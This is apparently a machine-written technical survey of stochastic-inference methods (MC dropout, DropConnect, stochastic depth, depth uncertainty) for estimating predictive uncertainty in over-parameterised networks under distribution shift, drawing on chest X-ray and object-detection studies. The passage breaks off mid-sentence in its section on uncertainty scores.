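# Stochastic inference for uncertainty in over-parameterised networks, and whether it helps on shifted data

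## Over-parameterised networks, predictive uncertainty and shifted data

Stochastic inference means running a trained neural network several times on one input while changing part of the network at random, usually by switching off some of its weights or units. The average of the runs is the prediction, and the disagreement between them measures how uncertain it is. Researchers use the method because the probability that an image or text classifier gives with each answer is often too high, especially on data unlike its training data. Because each run uses a different part of the network, they have also used the method to work out which parts to reward or keep.

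In *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026) trained two standard image networks on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays from Stanford, and tested them on MIMIC-CXR, which comes from a different hospital system. One task was detecting a pneumothorax, air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. For the network DenseNet-121, the AUC (the chance that a randomly chosen positive scan scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one) fell from 0.935 to 0.810, yet its average confidence in its wrong answers on MIMIC-CXR was still 0.79. It gave eight scans without a pneumothorax a probability of at least 0.9 of having one. Heatmaps of the image regions behind those outputs looked just like the heatmaps for its correct detections, most of which centred on the upper right lung. Zhang and colleagues suspect that catheters placed on the right side had caused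 many of the CheXpert cases, so the network learned to use that location as a shortcut. They call the evidence suggestive, and eight images are too few to settle the question.

*Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (2023) uses the term silent failure for a wrong prediction with a high confidence score. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) note in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* that many of the errors classifiers make when moved to another hospital are silent.

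### Many weight settings, one training set

An over-parameterised network has more weights than it needs to fit its training data exactly. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) places the start of this regime at the interpolation threshold, where a model has just enough capacity for a perfect fit; among larger models, infinitely many weight settings can fit perfectly. Large networks often do well on new data of the same kind, although classical statistics would predict otherwise because a model that fits every point also fits the noise. One hypothesis is that the usual training procedure, which takes small steps on random batches of data, drifts towards simpler settings. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) argues more broadly that great flexibility does no harm if it comes with soft preferences for some solutions over others. On either account,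 something other than the data helps determine the final setting. A preference that works on the source data (used for training) may not suit the target data (the different data on which the model is then used or tested).

*Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (Slavutsky and Blei, 2025) gives a small example of how models that agree on the source data can disagree on shifted data. The numbers here are made up for illustration. Suppose a classifier computes the score $x_1 + w x_2 + b$ and turns it into a probability of disease with the logistic function $1/(1+e^{-\text{score}})$. In the source data $x_2$ equals 1 for every patient, perhaps because nobody changed a scanner setting. Then only the sum $w+b$ matters, so the parameter values $(w,b) = (0,0)$, $(2,-2)$ and $(-2,2)$ give identical predictions for every source patient, and more scans from the same hospital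 would not help us choose between them. For a patient from elsewhere with $x_1=1$ and $x_2=2$, however, they give scores of 1, 3 and −1, and probabilities of 0.73, 0.95 and 0.27.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many equally good predictors. Having many parameters is one cause, but not the only one. Their simplest example is an epidemic model with two unknown parameters. Early case counts determine only the growth rate, so parameter values that fit those counts equally well predict peaks that differ by orders of magnitude.

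They found the same pattern in large networks. They trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training. The copies had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test images, but two copies disagreed on 16% of those images on average. For the kinds of object that also appear in ObjectNet, a collection that shows them in more varied settings, they disagreed on about 25% of the ordinary images and 51% of ObjectNet's. Some of the increase is expected because ObjectNet's pictures are harder. Difficulty less easily explains their result with retinal photographs. Two classifiers had nearly identical calibration on four familiar camera types, so a developer with only those cameras could not have told them apart, yet their calibration differed markedly on a fifth type that was absent from training.

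### Sub-networks and masks

Masks can produce predictors that disagree using less compute than training 50 networks. A mask $m$ is a list of zeros and ones. Multiplying it entry by entry with the weights $W$ gives a sub-network, $m \odot W$, without the parts whose entries are zero. The entries can stand for single weights, units or whole blocks of layers. If 20 units can each be on or off, one stored set of weights contains $2^{20}$ sub-networks, about a million.

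A stochastic forward pass is one run of the network with a freshly drawn mask. The best-known way to produce such passes is MC dropout, which keeps switching units off at random during prediction. A sub-network can also be useful on its own, like the "winning tickets" that train as well alone as the full network does. With spare capacity, many masks plausibly leave source accuracy nearly intact. But the resulting sub-networks may not disagree on the inputs they get wrong, and a measure of uncertainty needs them to disagree there.

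### From disagreement to probability

Bayesian statistics supplies the usual justification for averaging over many predictors. It starts from a prior $p(W)$, a probability distribution over weight settings before any data come in. The training data $D$ then raise the probability of settings that predicted them well and lower that of the rest, which gives the posterior:

$$p(W\mid D)\ \propto\ p(W)\prod_i p(y_i\mid x_i,W).$$

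To predict the label $y$ of a new input $x$, one averages the predictions of all settings, each weighted by its posterior probability:

$$p(y\mid x,D)=\int p(y\mid x,W)\,p(W\mid D)\,dW.$$

Ordinary training amounts to putting all the probability on one setting of the weights. Nobody can compute the exact posterior for a modern network, because it has too many dimensions and too irregular a shape. In practice, one draws $J$ settings from an approximation to the posterior and takes the unweighted average of their predictions, $\frac{1}{J}\sum_j p(y\mid x,W_j)$. With masks, the weights can stay fixed and the distribution can be over the mask $m$ instead.

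Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, argue that averaging over weight settings matters most when the data leave the weights underspecified, because the posterior then contains many good settings that make different predictions. They add that settings that compute nearly the same function are redundant in the average, however different their weights. Averaging a thousand sub-networks with nearly identical predictions would therefore give a very stable answer but little information about its reliability.

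The average mixes two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, such as a blurred film that fits two diagnoses, and more data of the same kind would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, which more data could reduce. The standard way to separate them uses entropy, $H(p)=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$, which is 0 for a certain prediction and 0.693 for an even split between two classes. In the form that *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) sets out:

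$$\underbrace{H\big[p(y\mid x,D)\big]}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{p(W\mid D)}\,H\big[p(y\mid x,W)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\text{epistemic}.$$

If the three settings in the example above have equal weight, the average probability for the new patient is 0.65, and its entropy is 0.647. The three separate predictions have an average entropy of 0.452, so the remaining 0.195 is epistemic. For a source patient with $x_1=1$, all three settings give 0.73, so the epistemic part is zero.

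Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are easier to calculate than to define. *JUCAL* (2026) points out that measuring an additional feature can reduce aleatoric uncertainty, which is usually considered irreducible. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, argues that the border between the two kinds depends on the chosen definitions and class of models. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* goes further and argues that the literature gives each term several conflicting meanings. It seems safest to read the epistemic term as only the disagreement among the sampled predictors.

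Slavutsky and Blei also object that the classical posterior over weights stays the same wherever the new input lies, though a distant input ought to make predictions less certain. The spread of predictions can still grow with distance, as it does for the patient with $x_2=2$, but only if the sampled settings include some that differ in the relevant direction. If the approximation had kept only $(0,0)$ and settings close to it, the predictions for the new patient would all have been about 0.73.

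### Measuring confidence

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and how often the prediction is right. Of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct. Three measures recur in the literature, and for all of them lower is better. For $n$ examples, where $p_{ik}$ is the probability given to class $k$ and $y_i$ the true class, the first two are

$$\text{NLL}=-\frac1n\sum_{i}\log p_{i,y_i},\qquad \text{Brier}=\frac1n\sum_i\sum_k\big(p_{ik}-\mathbf 1[y_i=k]\big)^2.$$

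Negative log-likelihood (NLL) grows without limit as confidence in a wrong answer approaches 1. In a two-class problem, a wrong answer has an NLL of 2.30 at confidence 0.9 and 4.61 at 0.99. The Brier scores for the same two answers are 1.62 and 1.96, and the maximum is 2. Both measures improve with accuracy as well as calibration.

Expected calibration error (ECE) looks at calibration alone. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, sort predictions into groups $B_m$ of similar confidence and average the gaps between accuracy and mean confidence:

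$$\text{ECE}=\sum_m\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\big|.$$

Suppose a model makes 100 predictions in two groups of 50. The first group has confidence 0.9 and accuracy 0.7, and the second has confidence 0.6 and accuracy 0.6. The ECE is $0.5\times0.2+0.5\times0=0.10$. If there are two classes, the NLL is 0.719, slightly worse than the 0.693 from predicting 0.5 every time. Lowering the first group's confidence to 0.7 reduces the ECE to zero and the NLL to 0.642, while accuracy stays at 65%.

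Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) explain in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* that ECE depends on how one groups the predictions and is unstable on small test sets. A useless classifier can also score perfectly. If 1.2% of scans show pneumonia, a program that answers "no pneumonia, 98.8% sure" to every scan has an ECE of zero.

### What can shift

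A method may cope with one kind of distribution shift and fail under another. The most convenient kind to study is input corruption, in which the experimenter adds noise, blur or artificial snow to ordinary test images at a chosen strength and leaves the labels unchanged. Related datasets are separate collections for the same task, such as scans from two hospitals, and they tend to differ in several ways at once. Roschewitz and colleagues list differences in scanner, patient population and disease prevalence between the two X-ray collections that Zhang and colleagues used. They also warn that findings on artificial corruptions may not carry over to realistic shifts.

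A change in label frequencies can upset confidence even if diseased and healthy scans look exactly the same in both places. In that case Bayes' rule gives the correction from source $S$ to target $T$:

$$p_T(y\mid x)\ \propto\ p_S(y\mid x)\,\frac{p_T(y)}{p_S(y)}.$$

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, reported pneumonia in 34.2% of radiographs from Mount Sinai Hospital and 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). By this formula, a scan that correctly gets a 50% probability of pneumonia at Mount Sinai should get about 2.3% at the NIH. Networks trained on Mount Sinai scans and run on NIH scans had a calibration slope of 0.047, where 1 is ideal. The difference in pneumonia frequency probably doesn't fully explain this poor calibration, since different text-reading programs produced the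 two hospitals' labels.

Target data may also contain new classes. A network that must divide its probability among five known diseases cannot correctly classify a sixth, so the best outcome is a warning that its prediction is unreliable.

### Accuracy, calibration and detection are separate aims

A method can raise accuracy on the target data, make confidence there match accuracy, or flag inputs that do not belong to the source distribution (out-of-distribution detection). Success at one is weak evidence of success at the others. For example, Zhang and colleagues' second network, a ResNet-50, lost accuracy on pneumothorax at the new hospital (AUC fell from 0.914 to 0.836), while its ECE improved from 0.080 to 0.022. They think the higher frequency of pneumothorax there happened to offset the network's earlier underconfidence.

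A model can rank cases well on shifted data and still miss most positive cases at its original cut-off. A DenseNet-121 that Chapagai and colleagues trained on NIH scans was good at ranking Stanford patients with edema above those without it, with an AUC above 0.82. But with the cut-off tuned at the NIH, the model detected 0.8% of the edema cases at Stanford, compared with 42.4% at the NIH.

Detecting shifted data is a different task from predicting a classifier's errors on it. Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify the hospital a radiograph came from, and it was right for 99.95% of NIH scans. Such a network would be very good at detecting scans from a new hospital, but it would not identify which of them the pneumonia classifier gets wrong. If the new hospital rejected every scan the network flagged, it would reject nearly all its own scans and have almost none left to classify.

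### Deep ensembles and temperature scaling

New uncertainty methods have two established ones to beat. One is the deep ensemble, which averages the predicted probabilities of several networks of the same design, trained separately from different random starts. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) proposed it as a non-Bayesian alternative. Wilson and Izmailov argue instead that the ensemble approximates the Bayesian average, often better than methods that explore the surroundings of a single solution, because separate starts end in distant regions of weight space where the networks compute substantially different functions. *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective* (2021) makes the approximation explicit by replacing the posterior with a set of spikes, one at each trained solution. Both accounts depend on separate training runs, which is a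 problem for masks because all the sub-networks of one network share the weights of a single run. However, an ensemble of five networks needs five times the training and storage, and five runs per prediction. *Flowing with Confidence* (2026) identifies these requirements as the limit on using ensembles in large or memory-poor systems.

Temperature scaling costs almost nothing. A classifier produces a list of raw scores $z$, which the softmax function turns into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. Temperature scaling divides the scores by one positive number $T$ first:

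$$\hat p=\text{softmax}(z/T).$$

A $T$ above 1 softens the probabilities and a $T$ below 1 sharpens them. One chooses the $T$ that minimises NLL on labelled data held out from training. Guo and colleagues made the method popular for neural networks, though *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) traces the idea to a 1958 statistical test. Dividing the scores by a positive number keeps them in the same order, so the predicted class and the accuracy don't change.

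The two methods reflect different diagnoses of overconfidence. Guo and colleagues observed that once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, training can lower the loss further just by making the network more confident. If this is the cause, a single number may correct much of the overconfidence. Wilson and Izmailov say the fundamental cause is the use of a single weight setting, which ignores the disagreement between settings. In that case, the correction has to vary from input to input. Mattei and Loureiro consider overconfidence in over-parameterised networks more complex than simple overfitting.

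A single temperature cannot calibrate both groups in the two-group example. A $T$ of about 2.6 would lower the overconfident group's confidence from 0.9 to 0.7, but it would also lower the well-calibrated group's from 0.6 to 0.54. With two classes, temperature scaling keeps predictions in the same order of confidence, so it cannot help identify which ones are wrong.

Temperature scaling also relies on held-out data that resemble the data to come. Zhang and colleagues fitted a temperature on CheXpert for each combination of two networks and two diseases, and all four came out below 1. At the other hospital, these temperatures barely changed the ECE but raised average confidence on wrong answers in all four cases, for example from 0.79 to 0.82 for DenseNet-121 on pneumothorax. The fit used only 202 images, of which about seven showed a pneumothorax, based on the 3.5% frequency they give. Mattei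 and Loureiro suggest ruling out temperatures below 1 when the calibration set is too small. Under that rule, all four temperatures would have stayed at 1, leaving the networks' outputs unchanged.

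## Choosing what to randomise in the forward pass

Averaging over sub-networks requires a rule for drawing them. Most methods take this rule from a technique that already adds randomness during training to prevent overfitting. Dropout, the standard example, sets a random selection of units to zero at every training step, so that no unit can rely too heavily on particular others. It is normally turned off after training. In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2016) introduced MC dropout, which leaves it on, and argued that averaging the outputs of repeated runs approximates the Bayesian average over weight settings. Later methods drop single weights, image regions or whole blocks of layers, or randomise something else, such as normalisation statistics or activation functions. Many of them reuse Gal and Ghahramani's argument and so share its weaknesses.

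### Dropout as a distribution over weights

Let $M$ be the learned weight matrix of one layer. For each unit $j$ that feeds into the layer, dropout draws a number $z_j$ that is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. The layer then uses

$$W = M\,\mathrm{diag}(z_1,\dots,z_K).$$

A zero for an input unit removes that unit's column of $M$, which holds all the connections from it. The probability of keeping a unit is $p$, so the drop rate is $1-p$. $M$ and $p$ define a distribution $q(W)$ over weight matrices. With two input units and $p=0.8$, $q$ gives probability 0.64 to the full matrix, 0.16 to each matrix with one column missing, and 0.04 to the matrix of zeros.

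The aim is to make $q$ resemble the posterior. The usual measure of mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,r)=\mathbb{E}_q[\log q(W)-\log r(W)]$, which is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. Nobody can compute the divergence from an unknown posterior, but an identity gets round the problem:

$$\log p(D)=\mathrm{KL}\big(q(W)\,\|\,p(W\mid D)\big)+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(D\mid W)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(W)\,\|\,p(W)\big)}_{\text{evidence lower bound}}.$$

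The left side does not depend on $q$, so raising the evidence lower bound reduces the mismatch by the same amount. Fitting $q$ this way is called variational inference. The bound has a likelihood term and a penalty term. In the appendix to *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) match each term to a part of ordinary training.

The likelihood term, $\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(D\mid W)]$, is a sum over training examples. Computing it exactly would require a forward pass for every possible mask, so each training step instead draws one mask per example and computes $-\log p(y_i\mid x_i,\hat W_i)$. This is the usual training loss for a classifier and, up to scale, the squared error for regression with normally distributed noise. A gradient step on the likelihood term is therefore an ordinary step of dropout training.

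For the penalty term, suppose the prior gives every weight an independent normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $1/l$. If the layer has many units, Gal and Ghahramani approximate the divergence from this prior by $\frac{p\,l^2}{2}\|M\|^2$ plus terms that do not involve $M$. This is weight decay, the customary penalty on large weights. Dividing by the number of training examples $N$ gives, for a classifier, the familiar objective

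$$\frac1N\sum_{i}-\log p(y_i\mid x_i,\hat W_i)+\lambda\|M\|^2,\qquad \lambda=\frac{p\,l^2}{2N}.$$

The formula also gives the prior implied by a given weight decay $\lambda$. With 50,000 examples, $p=0.9$ and $\lambda=0.0001$, that prior has a standard deviation of 0.30. People who tune weight decay for accuracy are therefore also choosing a prior, probably without intending to.

For prediction, one draws $T$ matrices from $q$, which approximates the posterior, runs one stochastic forward pass with each, and averages the results. The network itself does not change, and the passes can run in parallel. Standard dropout instead makes a single pass with the weights multiplied by $p$, which often, but not always, comes close to the average. In *Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks with Bernoulli Approximate Variational Inference*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) put dropout after every layer of LeNet,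 a small image classifier built from convolutions (filters that slide across the image). This network did worse with the single pass than one with dropout in the last layers alone, but when they averaged 50 passes, it beat all the other variants on both handwritten digits and the small photographs of CIFAR-10.

Gal and Ghahramani's 2016 paper also includes a simple test of extrapolation. They trained networks on about 200 measurements of carbon dioxide at the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii, then asked for predictions far outside the training period. The predictions were implausible with or without repeated passes, but the repeated passes also gave a wide band of uncertainty. Its width depended heavily on the network's design. For a network with tanh units, they drew a band of eight standard deviations, presumably because the two standard deviations they used elsewhere would have been barely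 visible.

### Which steps are approximations

Drawing one mask per example adds noise to training but no bias, and the error from using a finite number of passes $T$ shrinks as $T$ grows. The penalty term is harder to justify. Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018), in *Variational Bayesian dropout*, point out that its divergence is undefined, because dropout puts all its probability on a finite set of matrices and a normal prior gives any such set probability zero.

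Gal and Ghahramani avoided an infinite divergence by replacing each point with a very narrow normal distribution. The divergence still becomes infinite as the width goes to zero, so they stopped at the smallest width a computer can represent and treated the resulting large number as a constant. Gal later proposed rounding all the weights to a grid. Hron and colleagues proved that both methods lead to the same limit after subtracting a constant that grows without bound. They call this limit the quasi-KL divergence. It is $\mathbb{E}_q[\log q(W)-\log p(W)]$, where $q(W)$ is now a probability and $p(W)$ a density. For dropout, the first term depends only on the probability $p$, and the second equals $\frac{p\,l^2}{2}\|M\|^2$ plus a constant.

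The weight decay objective can therefore still be used for training, but it is no longer a lower bound on $\log p(D)$. Hron and colleagues suggest this may be why people have to choose the prior by trial and error on validation data, whereas in other variational methods they can choose it by maximising the bound.

Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, object to $q$ itself. It can have an enormous number of separate peaks, but the position of the full network's peak fixes all the others, because they are the same weights with some set to zero. The peaks therefore make $q$ look like a richer description of the posterior than it is, and they are there even when the true posterior has only one. In a toy regression with ten weights, they listed all 1,024 masked versions of the fitted model, and none was the true function, so MC dropout gave it zero probability.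 They call the method essentially non-Bayesian.

The zero is less serious than it sounds, because a deep ensemble of five networks almost certainly misses the exact truth too, and its average can still be very good. Their point about $p$ seems more serious. The developer sets $p$, so training changes $M$ but not the probability of each mask. Dropout can therefore show more uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs only if training has made the sub-networks agree on familiar inputs and left them free to differ elsewhere, which the derivation does not guarantee. Some methods learn the mask probabilities, so training can change those too. When the probabilities are fixed, the case for any particular kind of randomness has to rest on experiments.

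### Dropping weights or image regions

DropConnect draws a separate zero or one for each weight, so it removes individual connections and leaves every unit in place. The same derivation applies with a larger set of masks. In *Representation of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks Through Sampling*, McClure and Kriegeskorte (2016) compared DropConnect with dropout on handwritten digits, adding increasing amounts of noise to the test images. They kept each unit or weight with probability 0.5 and averaged the outputs of 100 passes.

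Sampling at prediction time barely affected accuracy on clean digits. In a fully connected network (where each unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer), it reduced the error from 1.45% to 1.42% with dropout and from 1.33% to 1.30% with DropConnect. Calibration improved at every noise level because the sampled networks became less certain as the digits became harder to read. In a convolutional network, dropout was instead the more accurate method, with an error of 0.46% against 0.59% for DropConnect. McClure and Kriegeskorte suspect that neighbouring image patches carry such similar information that removing single weights of a filter does little to prevent overfitting. Yet the convolutional networks with DropConnect were very well calibrated even on extremely noisy digits. The most accurate sampling method is therefore not necessarily the best calibrated, although digits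 with artificial noise are an easy test.

DropBlock is also motivated by the similarity of neighbouring patches. If dropout removes one position from a convolutional layer's output, the network can recover most of the information from the positions around it, so DropBlock removes a contiguous region instead. Müller, Rögelein and Stache (2026), in *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning*, tested DropBlock in three object detectors. In two of them, it severely reduced accuracy when placed anywhere except in the last layer of the backbone, the part of the network that extracts image features. It may do better near the detector's output, where an earlier team had used it successfully.

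### Networks trained without dropout

Many networks use batch normalisation instead of dropout. For each unit, it subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation. During training it computes both from the current mini-batch, the small random group of examples used in that step, so the output for one image depends on which other images are in the batch. After training, the network normally uses a fixed mean and standard deviation from the whole training set.

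Teye, Azizpour and Smith (2018), in *Bayesian Uncertainty Estimation for Batch Normalized Deep Networks*, bring this randomness back at prediction time. For each pass, they draw a new mini-batch from the training data and use its means and standard deviations to normalise the new input. Every pass uses the whole network but scales its units differently. The method needs no retraining, but it requires access to the training data and the same batch size as in training. The batch size determines the amount of noise. If a unit's input has a standard deviation of 1, its batch mean has a standard deviation of about 0.18 with 32 examples and 0.06 with 256.

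Teye and colleagues follow the same variational argument, but to arrive at weight decay they must also assume batch normalisation in every layer without its usual learned scale and shift, uncorrelated units within a layer, and a large training set and batch size. In their tests on CIFAR-10 and eight regression datasets, the method beat a baseline with constant uncertainty on nearly every dataset and was on par with other approximate Bayesian methods. It is limited on shifted data because all the random statistics come from the source data.

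One can also add dropout to a network that was trained without it. Ledda, Fumera and Roli (2023) studied this for regression in *Dropout Injection at Test Time for Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification*. Only a narrow range of drop rates is useful. The network has not learned to work with missing units, so its error climbs quickly as the drop rate rises. At very low rates, the predictions stay accurate but hardly vary, which makes the network look far too certain.

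Their remedy is to keep the drop rate low and multiply the variance $\hat\sigma_n^2$ of each prediction by a constant, which they fit on held-out data:

$$C=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{(y_n-\hat y_n)^2}{\hat\sigma_n^2}.$$

Suppose two predictions have squared errors of 4 and 1, and the passes give variances of 0.5 and 0.25. Multiplying the variances by $C=6$ raises them to 3 and 1.5, and the average NLL (leaving out a constant) drops from 2.48 to 0.88. On eight tabular datasets and five crowd-counting benchmarks, Ledda and colleagues found that dropout injection with this correction could compete with training with dropout from the start. The correction has much the same limits as temperature scaling. The variational derivation does not cover injection, because training never adjusted the weights to perform well under random masks.

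### Depth as the random quantity

A mask over hundreds of units has too many possible values to average over exactly. The depth of a network has only a few. Antorán, Allingham and Hernández-Lobato (2020), in *Depth Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, treat the number of blocks an input passes through as the unknown. After each block $i$ they send the intermediate result straight to the output layers, which yields a prediction for that depth. The final prediction is

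$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_{i=0}^{D}\alpha_i\,p(y\mid x,\ \text{depth}=i),$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the posterior probability of depth $i$. A single forward pass produces every term, because the computation for a deep sub-network contains the computations for all the shallower ones. And unlike dropout's masks, the depths have probabilities that depend on the data. Depths too shallow to explain the training labels get little weight.

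If the likelihood is maximised directly, the depth that is slightly ahead receives most of the gradient, which puts it further ahead until it has all the probability. Antorán and colleagues avoid this by maximising an evidence lower bound over the weights and the $\alpha_i$ together, which lets several depths learn to predict well before the probabilities settle. At the optimum, the $\alpha_i$ equal the exact posterior over depth, but only for that one setting of the weights.

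The depth uncertainty network tested was a ResNet-50 with 13 possible depths. On rotated digits, every method lost accuracy quickly beyond 30 degrees, but the depth uncertainty network and a ResNet that skipped blocks at random were the least overconfident. On CIFAR-10 images with added corruptions, the depth uncertainty network was the most robust single-network method, but deep ensembles were clearly better at every level of corruption. At the highest level, its log-likelihood matched that of an ensemble of about 1.8 networks, and it took only 2% more time than an ordinary forward pass. Ensembles of networks with different depths did better than ordinary ensembles, which suggests that varying the depth produces useful disagreement.

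### Monte Carlo stochastic depth

Residual networks, which include most modern image models, allow another way to vary depth. Each residual block computes a correction $F_l(x_l)$ and adds it to its input. If the correction is missing, the input simply passes through. Stochastic depth is a training technique that leaves out corrections at random, and Müller and colleagues keep it on for prediction. Their algorithm has these steps:

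1. Choose a drop rate and set $p_{\text{keep}}$ to one minus that rate.
2. In each selected block, draw a number $b$ for every image, equal to 1 with probability $p_{\text{keep}}$ and 0 otherwise.
3. Multiply the block's correction by $b$ and divide it by $p_{\text{keep}}$.
4. Add the result to the block's input and pass the sum on: $x_{l+1}=x_l+\frac{b}{p_{\text{keep}}}F_l(x_l)$.
5. Repeat the whole pass $T$ times with new draws and average the predictions.

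The division in step 3 keeps the block's average output unchanged. If the input is 2, the correction 0.5 and $p_{\text{keep}}$ 0.8, the output is 2.625 in 80% of passes and 2 in the rest, so the mean is 2.5, the same as without dropping. This holds for one block at a time, but later blocks are non-linear, so the average over complete passes can differ from the full network's output. In this form the method saves no time, because the network computes every correction, including those it discards.

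Müller and colleagues derive the method the same way as MC dropout, but with whole blocks instead of units. They acknowledge that the divergence from a continuous prior is ill-posed here too, and describe standard training as a practical proxy for the evidence lower bound. Their case for the method therefore rests mainly on their experiments.

### Tests on object detection

Müller and colleagues compared MC dropout, DropBlock and stochastic depth in the detectors Faster R-CNN, YOLOv8x and RT-DETRx. They used COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs in which a detector must find, outline and name the objects. They started from trained detectors and continued training with the random layers switched on. With too little of this further training, the models tolerated drop rates of only about 0.01, which fits Ledda and colleagues' finding about dropout injection.

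The table gives the selected configuration for each method. Mean average precision (mAP) measures detection accuracy from 0 to 1. AUARC is the average share of the remaining detections that are correct as detections are discarded from most to least uncertain, with uncertainty measured by entropy. Higher is better for both.

| Detector | Method | Random layers | Drop rate | mAP | ECE | AUARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
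| Faster R-CNN | MC dropout | all | 0.20 | 0.270 | 0.213 | 0.680 |
| Faster R-CNN | DropBlock | all | 0.20 | 0.258 | 0.200 | 0.653 |
| Faster R-CNN | Stochastic depth | layer 4 | 0.10 | 0.266 | 0.247 | 0.741 |
| YOLOv8x | MC dropout | last 15 | 0.20 | 0.505 | 0.060 | 0.668 |
| YOLOv8x | DropBlock | last | 0.05 | 0.473 | 0.063 | 0.771 |
| YOLOv8x | Stochastic depth | first 15 | 0.05 | 0.496 | 0.035 | 0.778 |
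| RT-DETRx | MC dropout | last 6 | 0.20 | 0.484 | 0.088 | 0.726 |
| RT-DETRx | DropBlock | last | 0.20 | 0.420 | 0.077 | 0.813 |
| RT-DETRx | Stochastic depth | last 6 | 0.20 | 0.463 | 0.073 | 0.784 |

MC dropout had the highest mAP in every detector. Stochastic depth always ranked detections by uncertainty better than MC dropout did. Its calibration was better in two detectors and worse in Faster R-CNN.

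Stochastic depth's largest gain in calibration over MC dropout was on YOLOv8x, with an ECE of 0.035 against 0.060. The two configurations also differ in which layers are random and in the drop rate, so the gap can't be attributed to the method alone. Most of the apparent advantage disappears when Müller and colleagues average ECE over all workable settings for each placement. With randomness in the first half of the layers, the average was 0.048 for stochastic depth and 0.056 for MC dropout. With randomness in the last half, it was 0.060 for stochastic depth and 0.059 for MC dropout.

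If each of the 15 layers drops its correction independently 5% of the time, 46% of passes ($0.95^{15}$) drop nothing. About nine of the 20 passes would then be identical runs of the full network.

The comparison on RT-DETRx is the fairest because both configurations have the same layers, drop rate and number of passes. Stochastic depth improved ECE from 0.088 to 0.073 and AUARC from 0.726 to 0.784, but lowered mAP by 0.021. Removing a whole block changes the output more than removing scattered units, and Müller and colleagues think this explains both the better ranking and the lower accuracy. They chose each configuration by its mAP and AUARC on the same validation images they report, so small differences are weak evidence. They also compared the random methods only with one another, so we can't conclude from these results whether any of them is better calibrated than the ordinary detector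 with a temperature fitted to it.

### Where to put the random layers

The placement of the random layers changed the results about as much as the choice of method, and the direction of the effect differed between detectors. In YOLOv8x, moving stochastic depth from the first half of the layers to the last half worsened the average ECE from 0.048 to 0.060 but improved AUARC from 0.771 to 0.823. The best placement therefore depends on whether a user needs well-calibrated probabilities or needs to find likely errors. In RT-DETRx, the last half was better on both measures. For example, MC dropout's average ECE was 0.109 in the first half and 0.077 in the last.

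The results for Faster R-CNN show no clear pattern. Müller and colleagues recommend early layers for calibration, and their averages support this for MC dropout. For stochastic depth, the first layer alone did better than the last layer alone (0.231 against 0.244), but the first half did slightly worse than the last half (0.226 against 0.218). It seems best to tune placement for each network, on data not used in the final test.

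### The detectors on COCO-O

COCO-O contains the same kinds of object as COCO, but shows them in bad weather or as paintings, cartoons, sketches, handmade objects and tattoos. The mAP of YOLOv8x with stochastic depth fell from 0.491 on ordinary photographs to 0.148 on tattoos, while the average entropy of its predictions rose by only 21%. With MC dropout, mAP fell from 0.499 to 0.156 and entropy rose by 22%. RT-DETRx lost about 69% of its mAP with either method, and its entropy rose by a third.

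Entropy did not track accuracy closely across image types either. YOLOv8x with MC dropout had an mAP of 0.382 on paintings and 0.261 on handmade objects, but its entropy was practically the same on both.

Faster R-CNN's entropy changed much more. Between photographs and tattoos, it nearly doubled with MC dropout and slightly more than doubled with stochastic depth, while mAP fell from about 0.27 to 0.06. Part of the contrast with the other two detectors may come from the entropy formulas, which differ because Faster R-CNN's class probabilities sum to one while the other detectors give each class a separate probability. Still, the type of detector mattered far more than the type of randomness. Across all three detectors and six kinds of shifted image, MC dropout and stochastic depth never differed by more than 0.021 in mAP.

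Stochastic depth improved calibration on ordinary photographs in two detectors, but Müller and colleagues give no ECE for COCO-O, so the improvement may or may not carry over. A small rise in entropy is also partly to be expected, because a detector discards candidate objects below a confidence threshold before the entropy is computed, and an object it misses completely has no prediction from which to compute entropy.

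## Turning repeated passes into an uncertainty score and checking it

Running a classifier $T$ times on one input with stochastic passes produces $T$ lists of class probabilities. To flag unreliable predictions, a user has to reduce these lists to a single score. Several scores are in common use, and they can rank the same inputs differently.

Let $p_t$ be the list from pass $t$. The mean prediction, $\bar p=\frac1T\sum_t p_t$, serves as the answer, and its entropy $H(\bar p)$ is the predictive entropy. Averaging the entropies of the separate passes gives the expected entropy. The difference between the two is the mutual information:

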